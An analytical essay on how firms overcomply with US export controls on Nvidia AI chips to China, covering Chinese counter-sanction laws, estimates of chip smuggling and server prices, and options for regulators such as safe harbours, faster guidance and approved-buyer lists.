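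Beijing was holding back sales of Nvidia H200 chips that Washington had licensed. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (Straits Times, 2026) relayed a report that officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited numbers. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) adds that this was less than half of what the companies had asked for, so they must have wanted more than 400,000. American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten buyers had the maximum, Washington had approved as many as a million chips, and Beijing might let in less than a fifth of them.

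ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of AI training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

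Both cases show that the buyer's government can refuse to let trade recover even when the seller wants to return. Neither shows that overcompliance makes an offer worthless, because Nvidia stopped selling H20s on BIS's orders and never stayed away by choice. Chinese officials who have seen American chips disappear and reappear have good reason to protect domestic chipmakers, largely regardless of whether a regulator or a nervous supplier caused the interruption. Overcompliance adds to the interruptions, but it is impossible to say how much it has added to Beijing's distrust.

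Firms that have pulled out voluntarily may still be slower to return than Nvidia was. A lender that has dropped Chinese-backed data centres must review its borrowers again, and a neocloud may have leased its chips to another tenant for three years. In the data on sanctions, trade stayed low for years after governments lifted them, which suggests that this delay can be long.

### China's penalties for firms that obey foreign rules

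Beijing has built up a set of laws that make it risky to follow foreign restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Chinese measure | Date | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | September 2020 | Trade and investment limits on foreign firms that cut off Chinese companies without a commercial reason |
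| Blocking rules | January 2021 | Orders forbidding anyone in China to apply certain foreign measures |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | June 2021 | Counter-sanctions, and lawsuits by Chinese companies against those who carry out foreign sanctions |
| Supply chain regulations | April 2026 | Investigations and penalties for foreign firms that interrupt normal trade with Chinese companies |
| Regulations on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction | April 2026 | A "Malicious Entity List" of foreigners who promote or carry out measures that Beijing has found unlawful |

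China's supply chain regulations come closest to a penalty for overcompliance. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) notes that earlier rules mostly responded to foreign governments, whereas Article 15 lets the authorities act on a company's own conduct. The article covers foreign firms that break "normal market transaction principles" and interrupt trade with Chinese companies. Penalties include bans on trading with China or investing there.

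Lawyers disagree about how much harm a refusal must do to fall under Article 15. Morgan Lewis reads the article as requiring actual or possible damage to Chinese supply chains. On that reading, a cloud firm that turned away one small Chinese tenant would face little risk. The law firm Debevoise, in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), thinks discrimination against a Chinese company in a single transaction may be enough.

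A chip seller that refuses a customer because American law requires it can say it had no choice, though Debevoise thinks Beijing could still retaliate against it. A seller that refuses lawful business doesn't have that excuse. But whether a sale is lawful may depend on a reading of BIS rules that American lawyers dispute.

Under China's regulations on extraterritorial jurisdiction, the justice ministry first decides whether a foreign measure is unlawful. If it is, nobody may carry it out, and a Chinese company that suffers losses can sue. Only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption, so an American firm's Chinese subsidiary could apply but its parent could not. In areas such as export control, other Chinese laws take priority if they provide otherwise, according to the full translation that Geopolitechs published in *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious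 Entities”*. It is therefore uncertain how far the regulations would apply in a dispute over chips.

So far Beijing has mostly used its powers in other disputes. In May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules, telling people in China not to apply American sanctions to five oil refineries. The justice ministry objected to European investigations of the scanner maker Nuctech in May and of the retailer JD.com in August (Xinhua, *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs*, 2026). In August China also barred six American organisations from doing business with Chinese partners because they had supported US sanctions over Xinjiang (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026).

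Private lawsuits may worry firms more, because a customer can sue without waiting for Beijing to punish a firm. The Chinese energy company Haiyue, which was not itself under sanctions, is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks over about $40 million that the banks froze or handed over under US sanctions. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun reports in *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* that a court in Nanjing awarded a Chinese company more than 80 million yuan (about $11 million) from a foreign partner that had stopped paying because of another country's sanctions.

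These risks change the calculation for a cautious seller. Suppose a seller has a $10 million order with a 10 per cent margin, and an 8 per cent chance that US officials find a violation and impose a penalty of twice the order's value. The seller would earn $1 million but expects to lose $1.6 million in penalties, so it refuses. If refusing also carries a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million Chinese penalty, the expected cost of refusing is $2 million, including the lost profit. That exceeds the $1.6 million expected cost of selling, so the seller should accept the order. Even a small chance of retaliation could therefore reduce overcompliance by firms with large sales in China. A firm with little other Chinese business might leave the market instead.

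On 17 November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against Washington itself if it persisted with the new chip rule, and asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The threat fits Drezner's model because it came with a demand that Washington could meet. The ministry did not say what it would do, so Washington cannot weigh the harm from retaliation against the drawbacks of softening the rule. In a similar dispute in August, however, the ministry responded to American limits on Chinese technology by tightening controls on drone exports to the United States.

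### When a firm hides its reasons

Some firms respond to such penalties with covert compliance, following a foreign restriction but blaming something else, such as a shortage or a change of strategy. For example, some European companies reportedly gave other reasons for leaving Cuba or Iran.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's highest court limited how far a firm can protect itself by staying silent about its motives. Telekom Deutschland had ended the bank's contracts soon after the United States restored sanctions on the bank. The court held that a firm may normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying the American sanctions, the firm has to prove that it was not.

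Lawyers advising companies in China now pay close attention to wording. Debevoise recommends that companies rewrite contract clauses that allow termination because of foreign sanctions, and that they avoid language that could sound discriminatory when announcing that they are moving suppliers out of China. The firm is not advising companies to lie, but its advice will leave fewer documents in which they say they are acting because of American rules.

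Covert compliance makes refusals harder for both Chinese customers and American officials to interpret. A Chinese customer that is told of a shortage may wait for supplies that will never come. American officials may underestimate how much lawful trade their rules have stopped, because companies are reluctant to put their reasons for refusing sales in writing. Researchers who rely on company statements will make the same mistake. Listed companies cannot hide everything, because American securities law requires them to tell investors about large losses, as Synopsys and Cadence did.

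Nvidia reportedly gave its 51 per cent instructions orally. It may have wanted Washington to know it was being cautious without giving Beijing a document to cite, or it may have been unsure of its policy. Several cloud companies talked to reporters within days, so if Nvidia wanted to keep the instructions secret, it failed.

### Can restraint head off a stricter rule?

Firms may hold back to persuade their own government that it does not need to act. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, people who want stricter rules must spend time and money organising and lobbying for them. If firms cut pollution voluntarily, those people would gain less from a law, and lobbying may no longer be worth the effort. Firms then end up with a weaker restriction than the law would have imposed.

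Suppose a full ban on some trade is worth 100 to its supporters, and getting it passed takes resources they value at 30. If the industry voluntarily stops three-quarters of the trade, a ban would gain them only another 25, so they give up, and the industry keeps a quarter of its business. But if the supporters have already used 25 of the 30, finishing takes only 5 more, and the industry would have to stop at least 95 per cent of the trade to deter them.

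Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American firms' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases, but this does not show that such reductions prevent laws.

Nvidia's November restrictions did not prevent the rule, which came out about ten days after the restrictions were first reported. They probably came too late to prevent it, because officials had spent months on the rule and had already done most of the work. For large operators, the restrictions were also much weaker than the rule.

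Officials could not easily check the restrictions either. Nvidia published no terms for its cloud customers and no figures on how many complied. American factories, by contrast, had to report their toxic releases publicly, so campaigners could see whether voluntary cuts were real. Regulators had little reason to rely on Nvidia's oral instructions when its chips kept reaching people who were not supposed to have them.

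Political conditions then worsened for Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, resigned in the week before the rule, and calls for tighter limits grew (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Even a well-designed voluntary limit might have failed in those circumstances, so this one case is weak evidence about whether the strategy can work. Nvidia adopted a stricter list of approved buyers in July, which gave Washington more time to judge the results, but four months later BIS still imposed licence requirements on two of the three countries where Nvidia had tightened its checks.

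Restraint can also weaken a firm's case against regulation. Chip sellers can plausibly argue that they do not know who rents their chips from a foreign data centre. When Nvidia asked cloud companies around the world to limit their Chinese business, it implied that it could find out, or at least expected its customers to. The request makes it harder for Nvidia to tell BIS during the comment period that the new limit is impossible to police.

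## Does it reduce evasion or move it elsewhere?

When a chip seller turns away a buyer in Singapore, the buyer's customers still want computing power. Some will do without it, buy Chinese chips or find a less cautious operator abroad. Others may turn to smuggled chips, which regulators cannot disable with a later rule. Overcompliance can therefore reduce diversion by cutting off smugglers' supply, or increase it by driving customers to them.

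### How a careful seller stops diversion

Diversion usually starts when a company outside China orders servers, which middlemen ship to China after delivery. If the seller refuses the order, the middlemen have no servers to ship.

A refusal prevents the most evasion when the buyer has no other seller to try. Suppose a suspicious buyer approaches ten resellers, each with a 90 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the buyer has a 65 per cent chance of finding one that agrees (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If Nvidia decides for all of them, with the same 90 per cent chance of refusing, the buyer's chance falls to 10 per cent.

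The known cases suggest that a few refusals could have prevented a lot of smuggling. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists public allegations from 2024 and 2025 involving chips with the combined computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two buyers account for nine-tenths of that total.

The South-East Asian company in the Supermicro case bought about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers. Prosecutors allege that it could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers sent most of them to China. The servers they specifically say arrived there were worth much less, $510 million in April and May 2025.

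The other is Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Missing chips may not have gone to China, and large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, so the two buyers' share of all smuggling is probably well below nine-tenths.

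Nvidia's checks in South-East Asia may also miss the main route into China. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of restricted chips re-exported to China, though they share their evidence only with paying clients. If they are right, a server that Nvidia declines to sell in Singapore and sells in Texas instead could still end up in Shenzhen.

### Who serves the buyers that careful sellers refuse?

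In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early described how third countries profit when one country stops trading with another. Buyers in the target country will pay more, and traders elsewhere supply them to earn the difference. Early found that much of this trade runs through countries friendly to the sanctioning government, because their traders have good access to its goods. One of his main examples is the United Arab Emirates, which re-exported American products to Iran.

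His work concerns formal sanctions, but a trader can earn the same premium when the original seller withdrew out of caution. Egorov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russian customs data, where shipments through friendly countries rose months before governments banned the goods.

The premium on AI chips is large. Nvidia's B300 server, which US rules bar from China, costs about $550,000 in the United States and sold in China for about $1 million in April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that resellers were quoting $3 million by December. If the penalty is twice the deal's value, a server assembler on a 2 per cent margin should refuse a sale once the chance of a penalty passes 1 per cent. A smuggler that buys at the US price should refuse at about 22 per cent if it sells for $1 million, and at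 about 41 per cent if it sells for $3 million. These figures overstate the risk smugglers would accept, because several middlemen usually share the premium and prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine. Even so, a doubtful sale that isn't worth making for a careful assembler can be very attractive to another seller.

The change also makes the customer harder to identify. A data-centre operator in Malaysia knows which Chinese company is renting its chips, and BIS can ask it for records or, since November, make it apply for a licence. Nobody outside China has comparable information about who uses a smuggled server. Even the owner's name may reveal little about the user, because many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware for fear of American sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. They rent it from others instead,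 at up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month, according to Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown*.

Large companies also have better alternatives to smuggling. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. A start-up with no foreign business has less to lose from breaking American rules and less power to get priority from a domestic chipmaker. Small customers therefore probably shift a larger share of their refused demand to smuggling. BIS left these customers free to rent abroad, but cautious sellers now exclude them.

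### What if a fifth of the demand moves to smugglers?

Suppose, for illustration, that refusals end lawful rentals of 100,000 chips to Chinese companies, and that 20 per cent of the demand moves to smuggled chips. Chinese companies can then use 80,000 fewer chips. But they also have 20,000 chips inside China, whereas before they had only rented chips that an operator could turn off.

Given the purpose of the controls, that is a good result only if a smuggled chip is less than five times as harmful as a rented one. Above that threshold, the 20,000 smuggled chips do more damage than the original 100,000 rented ones. In general, refusal backfires when a smuggled chip is more than 1/d times as harmful as a rented one, where d is the share of demand that moves to smuggling.

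| Share of demand that moves to smuggling | Fall in chips available to Chinese companies | Smuggled chips added | How many times as harmful a smuggled chip must be for refusal to backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 5 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1.25 |

A smuggled chip is worse in some ways, because its owner can use it for years, including for military work that it would not entrust to a foreign operator. But it is less useful in other ways, because Nvidia refuses to service diverted systems and small batches from different brokers are hard to combine into one large cluster. A factor of 20 seems implausible to me as a general rule, but a factor of two does not, so the answer depends on whether d is nearer to 5 per cent or 50.

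If a rule is about to end the rentals a firm refuses, the rule will push the same customers towards smugglers anyway. Refusing early only makes them go sooner, and Chinese companies have fewer chips in the meantime. But if the law never forbids the business, as with a 300-chip tenant today, the refusal alone causes any smuggling that follows.

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate in 2025. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

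Epoch AI combined a version of that method with a second one that starts from the alleged diversions. The second method reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undiscovered schemes. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, so it counts four diverted chips for each one detected. It would count ten if the detection rate were 10 per cent, and 1.25 if the rate were 80 per cent. Epoch AI considered any rate in that range plausible, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

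| Estimate | Period | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (90% range 20,000 to 800,000) | Guesses at sales per reseller |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Unknown detection rate |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Mostly private data |

CNAS and Epoch AI agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's approach to the resale market.

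The 1.5-gigawatt figure is the power the chips need, which implies 750,000 to a million chips if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Nanos and colleagues support the estimate with trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap does not reflect evasion. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in China's figures for this trade but not in Taiwan's.

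To separate AI servers from ordinary ones, they looked at value per unit. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average jumped in 2026. They estimate that the trade visible in these statistics is worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. The public data are not "infallible", as they claim, because the customs category mixes AI servers with general-purpose ones and they had to infer the split from prices. Still, it is hard to think of a lawful product that would explain an average that high.

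C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together, these directly documented purchases and shipments come to less than 1 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so its study is good evidence that the routes exist but doesn't reliably measure how much trade passes through them.

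None of this evidence measures displacement. But Nvidia's large-scale refusals of lawful customers can't have caused smuggling to triple between 2024 and 2025, because they began afterward. Epoch AI's central estimates put smuggling at about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

### What happened when the H20 disappeared

The nearest thing to an experiment came in April 2025, when BIS stopped sales of the H20. A Chinese buyer that loses a lawful supply has the same alternatives whether the government cuts it off, as it did then, or the seller does.

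The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that smugglers did a brisk trade in the following three months. One of the largest sellers, whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", started up in February, amid speculation that Washington would stop H20 exports. The seller reportedly sold about $400 million of chips, according to Epoch AI. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in July, though Epoch AI could not tell whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged H20 purchases.

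The sequence suggests that smuggling replaced some of the halted sales. Nvidia had been selling about $4.6 billion of H20s a quarter, so if the halt caused all $1 billion of smuggling, smugglers replaced roughly a fifth of the lost sales by value. On the same assumption, they replaced nearly four-fifths of the lost computing power, because they dealt mainly in stronger chips. By Epoch AI's conversions, the smuggled chips were equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, and a quarter's H20s to about 56,000.

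The halt surely did not cause all of it. Smugglers were already selling banned chips before April, and Nvidia's much faster B200 was becoming widely available at the time. One-fifth and four-fifths are therefore upper limits, at least for the sales that reporters found.

### What the price of a server shows

Two articles add later prices. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports the Financial Times's figures for mid-2026. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), tracks price quotes in Shenzhen until October. The table converts yuan at seven to the dollar.

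| Date | Quoted price of a B300 server in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $0.6 million | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | The Next Web |
| Mid-2026 | More than $1.1 million | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | More than $2.1 million | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | More than $2.4 million | 财经杂志 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | 方 |

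About three-quarters of the rise came before 10 October, so the November restrictions cannot explain most of it. The steepest part, from mid-2026 to September, overlaps with Nvidia's July white list, but it also follows BIS's guidance of 31 May and months of prosecutions. The Financial Times also blamed a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips. Nvidia began shipping H200s to China in August but expected no data-centre revenue from them (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), so lawful supply did little to relieve the shortage.

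Even a perfectly timed rise in the price of smuggled servers would not show whether overcompliance reduces evasion or moves it elsewhere. The price rises when a careful seller cuts off smugglers, because smuggled servers become scarcer, but it also rises when refused customers turn to smugglers, because demand grows. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the number of smuggled servers, which falls in the first and rises in the second.

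The limited evidence on quantities suggests scarcity. Shenzhen resellers told the South China Morning Post that B300s had run out and that buyers had to settle for older H200s, H100s or even A100s. The price of a server built around the five-year-old A100 had already tripled by mid-2026.

The quoted prices are somewhat suspect. A server bought for $3 million and rented out at 190,000 yuan a month would take about nine years to pay for itself, longer than it is likely to stay useful. Unless rents have risen several-fold since April, few people can be paying that price to rent the servers out. 财经杂志 followed one broker who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a deal. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty-salon owners had joined the trade, and many of the servers on offer did not exist.

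Rents are more informative about November. B300 rents inside China have risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November, while in the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Because the B300 is barred from China, the Chinese rent is in effect a price for using diverted chips. Operators elsewhere in Asia are trying to broker B300 capacity into the United States, according to the head of the trading firm Liquid Compute, quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

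Some customers who lost access abroad seem to be looking for diverted chips in China. For now they are probably bidding for servers already there, which raises rents without adding chips. Higher rents could pay for more smuggling next year, perhaps of servers that operators outside China are now selling off. Most of these customers may have lost access because of the rule rather than because a supplier was cautious.

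### Was the refused demand ever lawful?

Defenders of Nvidia's restrictions can reply that many of the buyers it refused were going to divert the chips anyway. If so, the demand for smuggling already existed, hidden behind orders that looked legitimate, and the refusals did not create it.

Refusals can be justified even if only some of the orders were for diversion. Suppose again that sellers refuse 100,000 chips, and that a fifth of the honest demand moves to smugglers. If 10 per cent of the orders were for diversion, refusal stops 10,000 smuggled chips but creates demand for 18,000 others. If 37 per cent were for diversion, it stops 37,000 and creates demand for about 13,000. Refusal breaks even when one-sixth of the orders were for diversion. If half of the would-be diverters find another supplier, that share rises to about 29 per cent.

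The 37 per cent is the share of Megaspeed's imported chips that Nvidia had not found at Megaspeed's sites. Investigators were examining Megaspeed because it seemed suspicious, so the average buyer's share must be much lower. Still, the reply is fairly strong when applied to the July white list, which covered companies buying hardware in countries where investigators had found diversion.

The case for overcompliance is much weaker when sellers refuse to supply any neocloud with Chinese tenants. Those tenants wanted to use chips outside China, and a data centre that earns rent from its chips has less reason to let the chips leave. Refusing an operator because of a small Chinese tenant removes a customer whom officials could have found, and does little to stop a company that never meant to run a data centre.

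Some Chinese demand for smuggled chips also existed while renting abroad was lawful. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites an early November Bloomberg report on documents in which the Chinese AI developer Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips on systems linked to the network of the state-owned China Telecom. Customers like these may prefer chips at home because they handle sensitive data or fear losing access abroad. Continuing to serve them overseas might not have kept them away from smugglers.

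### What could show displacement

Researchers would need to know how many chips smugglers moved before and after July and November 2026, and who bought them. Monthly customs data could help estimate the number. If refusals displaced demand, imports of expensive servers into China should rise a few months after each restriction, particularly through countries that the November rule does not name. If refusals closed smuggling routes, those imports should fall even as prices stay high.

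Counting new resellers is less useful, because many of them have nothing to sell. An estimate for 2026 that multiplied the number of sellers by typical sales, as CNAS did for 2024, would probably be far too high. Seizures are also ambiguous, since officials find more chips when they inspect more shipments, even if smuggling is falling. Chips seized per inspection would be a better measure, but only if officials kept choosing shipments in the same way.

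C4ADS could repeat its search of university purchases for July 2026 to January 2027 and compare the two winters. That would cover only buyers who publish their contracts, and many of them had ties to the government or the defence industry, so they were never the customers that cautious sellers gave up. Tracking the refused tenants would give better evidence. Operators know which Chinese companies they dropped in November, and if some of those companies later rent B300s in China, the operators' records would show which lost access because of a rule and which because a supplier was cautious.

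## What can governments do about it?

A government may be content to let firms overcomply. Two articles in the same 2023 volume of a law journal disagree about whether it should. Both are about sanctions, but their arguments partly apply to chip export controls.

### Are vague rules a mistake?

Verdier argues that firms' lost sales alone do not show that anything is wrong, because clearer rules would let companies do more business but abolishing sanctions would let them do even more. He asks whether overcompliance also defeats the government's aims, and doubts that anyone can show this. Vague rules mostly stop small deals, since a company with a valuable deal can pay for legal advice or ask officials, and saving the small deals may not be worth the officials' time. Exact rules also help evaders, some of whom have state backing. John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, has called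 official explanations of sanctions "little more than roadmaps" for violators. Verdier also suggests a less respectable reason for vagueness, which is that lawyers and compliance consultants earn more from unclear rules and may influence the agencies that write them.

Verdier thinks harm to innocent people is a better reason to act, because officials may give it too little weight. An exemption lets a bank process a small payment for medicine, but it doesn't make the payment worth the cost of checking. He therefore suggests the government might subsidise the checks.

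Smith and Poplin, in *Keeping Sanctions “Smart”*, see overcompliance as a threat to the policy itself. They treat sanctions as bargaining in which officials must control how much pressure they apply. When sanctions begin, firms that leave in a hurry add pressure that officials meant to hold in reserve. During talks, the target doubts that a deal would bring much relief. After a deal, officials can lift sanctions but cannot make companies trade. American officials urged European banks to do business with Iran after the 2015 nuclear agreement, but Iran still got a smaller economic boost than it had expected.

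The bargaining argument is weaker for AI chips, because Washington does not offer to trade away most of its chip controls. But part of Verdier's defence is also weaker for chips. He distinguishes sanctions, which are meant to hurt a country's economy, from money-laundering rules, where blocking an honest customer's payment achieves nothing. Chip controls are closer to money-laundering rules in this respect, since BIS does not want to hurt Chinese shopping sites and exempted their recommender systems.

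His point about evasion applies well to chips, since the November 2026 rule is partly a response to front companies that split AI chips to stay under a transistor limit. Officials could address both concerns by being exact about clearly safe business and less exact about business close to the limit.

### What chip companies told the government's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how companies were coping with the October 2022 and October 2023 chip export rules. For its December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, GAO analysed 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, a lawyer and two industry associations.

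Some companies had stopped dealing with customers they thought might concern BIS, and others had stopped exporting until they understood the rules. This is unusually direct evidence of overcompliance because it comes from the firms themselves. But GAO did not count the lost sales, and people who comment on a rule usually want to change it.

GAO sorted the complaints into ten categories, including the rules' breadth, their cost and the lack of time to prepare. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways. A company with a factory in China struggled to make sure its suppliers understood what they could still send, which disrupted its supplies. A supplier that misreads the rules may refuse lawful orders.

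According to GAO, BIS responded by clarifying definitions, publishing answers to common questions, simplifying the calculation of chip performance, creating three licence exceptions, meeting companies and asking for comments. It explained, for example, that the 2022 rule was not meant to cover internet routers. Some companies saw an improvement but wanted quicker answers and a chance to comment before rules took effect. GAO did not measure whether BIS's changes led firms to resume lawful sales.

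### Thresholds, safe harbours and approved lists

A clear threshold helps firms that refuse business because they don't know what the law covers. Its main drawback is that other firms will design chips to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20. BIS partly addressed this in 2023 by requiring sellers of certain chips just below the main limit to notify it before a sale. BIS then tells them within 25 days whether the sale needs a licence. GAO reports that BIS received 66 of these notifications in about a year, so the system was not overwhelmed.

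A threshold helps only if the firm can tell which side of it a deal is on, and a neocloud may not know who ultimately owns its tenants. A safe harbour would help the neocloud more, because a firm that took the stated steps would not face a penalty. OFAC came close to offering one in December 2022, when it told banks handling humanitarian payments that they could rely on the information they had in the ordinary course of business, unless they had reason to know that something was wrong.

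A chip version could protect an operator that confirms where a tenant's parent company is based, logs the tenant's connections and rents the tenant no more than 100 H100s. Evaders would learn the steps and try to fake them, but the low limit would make this tedious. An evader who wanted 10,000 H100s would need 100 false tenants, spread over at least 14 unlinked data centres because the limit of about 760 per data centre would still apply.

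Even a good safe harbour may not persuade an operator to take a Chinese tenant. Twenty B300 chips, at the late-November American rent of $7.19 an hour each, bring in about $1.26 million a year. If a Chinese tenant would pay 2 per cent more than the next customer, the operator would earn about $25,000 a year extra, and it will refuse the tenant if the checks cost more than that. Verdier's subsidy would cover the difference, but Congress seems very unlikely to pay companies to rent chips to Chinese tenants.

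An approved list saves each seller from investigating the same customer. The foundry rule uses one for chip designers, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, written by a former TSMC lawyer and a CSIS fellow, shows how such a list can also stop lawful trade. A 16-nanometre chip too weak to fall under the controls may still be stuck at the foundry if no trusted company will vouch for its performance. CSIS also cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders due to be packaged in China, even when the packaging company was on the approved list.

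Governments could also keep a list of approved buyers, as the diffusion rule would have done for data centres. CSIS warned that applicants might have to disclose trade secrets to Washington and give up business with China. But a government could publish its criteria and hear appeals, whereas Nvidia published no criteria for its white list. Sellers might, however, treat every company not yet on the list as suspect, so if approvals were slow, the list could cause more refusals than having no list. CSIS doubted that BIS had the capacity to monitor everything the 2025 rules required.

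### Quicker answers and more warning

Written guidance is easier to issue than a new rule, but it has to come quickly. BIS took more than a year to confirm that the licence requirement for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still applied after the diffusion rule ended, although companies had been asking, according to Holland & Knight. Until then, cautious sellers could not know whether they were giving up lawful sales. In 2022, by contrast, BIS answered the first questions about its chip rule within three weeks. The 2026 guidance also let data-centre operators keep using their chips only "until further notice", which is little help to an operator deciding whether to sign a five-year contract.

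A firm can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion about a particular deal, which may help other firms if BIS publishes it. Giving an opinion leaves officials less free to interpret the rules differently later. They may be reluctant to accept that, but an opinion they can easily abandon does little to reassure firms.

Faster licensing would help firms that turn customers away because a license would take too long. An executive order gives BIS 90 days from registering an application to decide it or refer it to the President, and many buyers will have gone elsewhere by then. BIS could shorten the wait by hiring more staff or publishing standard license conditions, as it did for the H200 in January 2026. If it only rushed its reviews, it would miss more cases of diversion.

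Transition periods give firms time to sort their customers before a rule takes effect. GAO reports that BIS put its 2022 and 2023 rules into force before taking comments partly to prevent stockpiling. That makes sense for chips, but buyers cannot stockpile computing time. BIS could therefore give advance notice of proposed limits on renting computing time and still limit chip sales without warning. Operators might sign long contracts before the rental limits took effect, so the final rule would have to cover existing contracts after a fixed date.

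Postponing a rule does not stop firms from anticipating it. BIS (2025) suspended a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. A supplier considering a three-year contract with such an affiliate in early 2026 could lawfully sign, but had good reason not to because the rule could return before the contract ended.

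Governments can at least give every firm the same warning of new rules. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports a notice that the White House had received a draft BIS rule for review in February. The government's regulatory agenda said that BIS planned to replace parts of the diffusion rule. Both were public, but neither gave the text or the date. By contrast, firms learned about the remote-access rule partly through leaks, which favour companies with good contacts in Washington.

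Public rules would also remove the guesswork that private is-informed letters cause. When BIS writes to one supplier, that supplier's competitors hear rumours and may stop selling things the letter does not mention. BIS uses letters because they are quick, and because Chinese buyers could use a public text to work out what to order from other suppliers before BIS could act. BIS could keep these advantages by sending the letter first and publishing an anonymous summary after, say, 60 days. TSMC's customers got something similar when BIS published the foundry rule two months after its letter to TSMC.

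### Reassuring banks, and forbidding firms to comply

A licence for the seller does not oblige a bank to finance the sale. In CSIS's *Methinks Thou Dost Comply Too Much*, the trade expert William Reinsch recalls a company that had a stack of OFAC licences for humanitarian trade with Iran but could not get financing. The banks would have earned too little to justify working out what the law allowed. Treasury officials who had toured the world pressing banks to obey sanctions later made similar trips to tell them not to overcomply.

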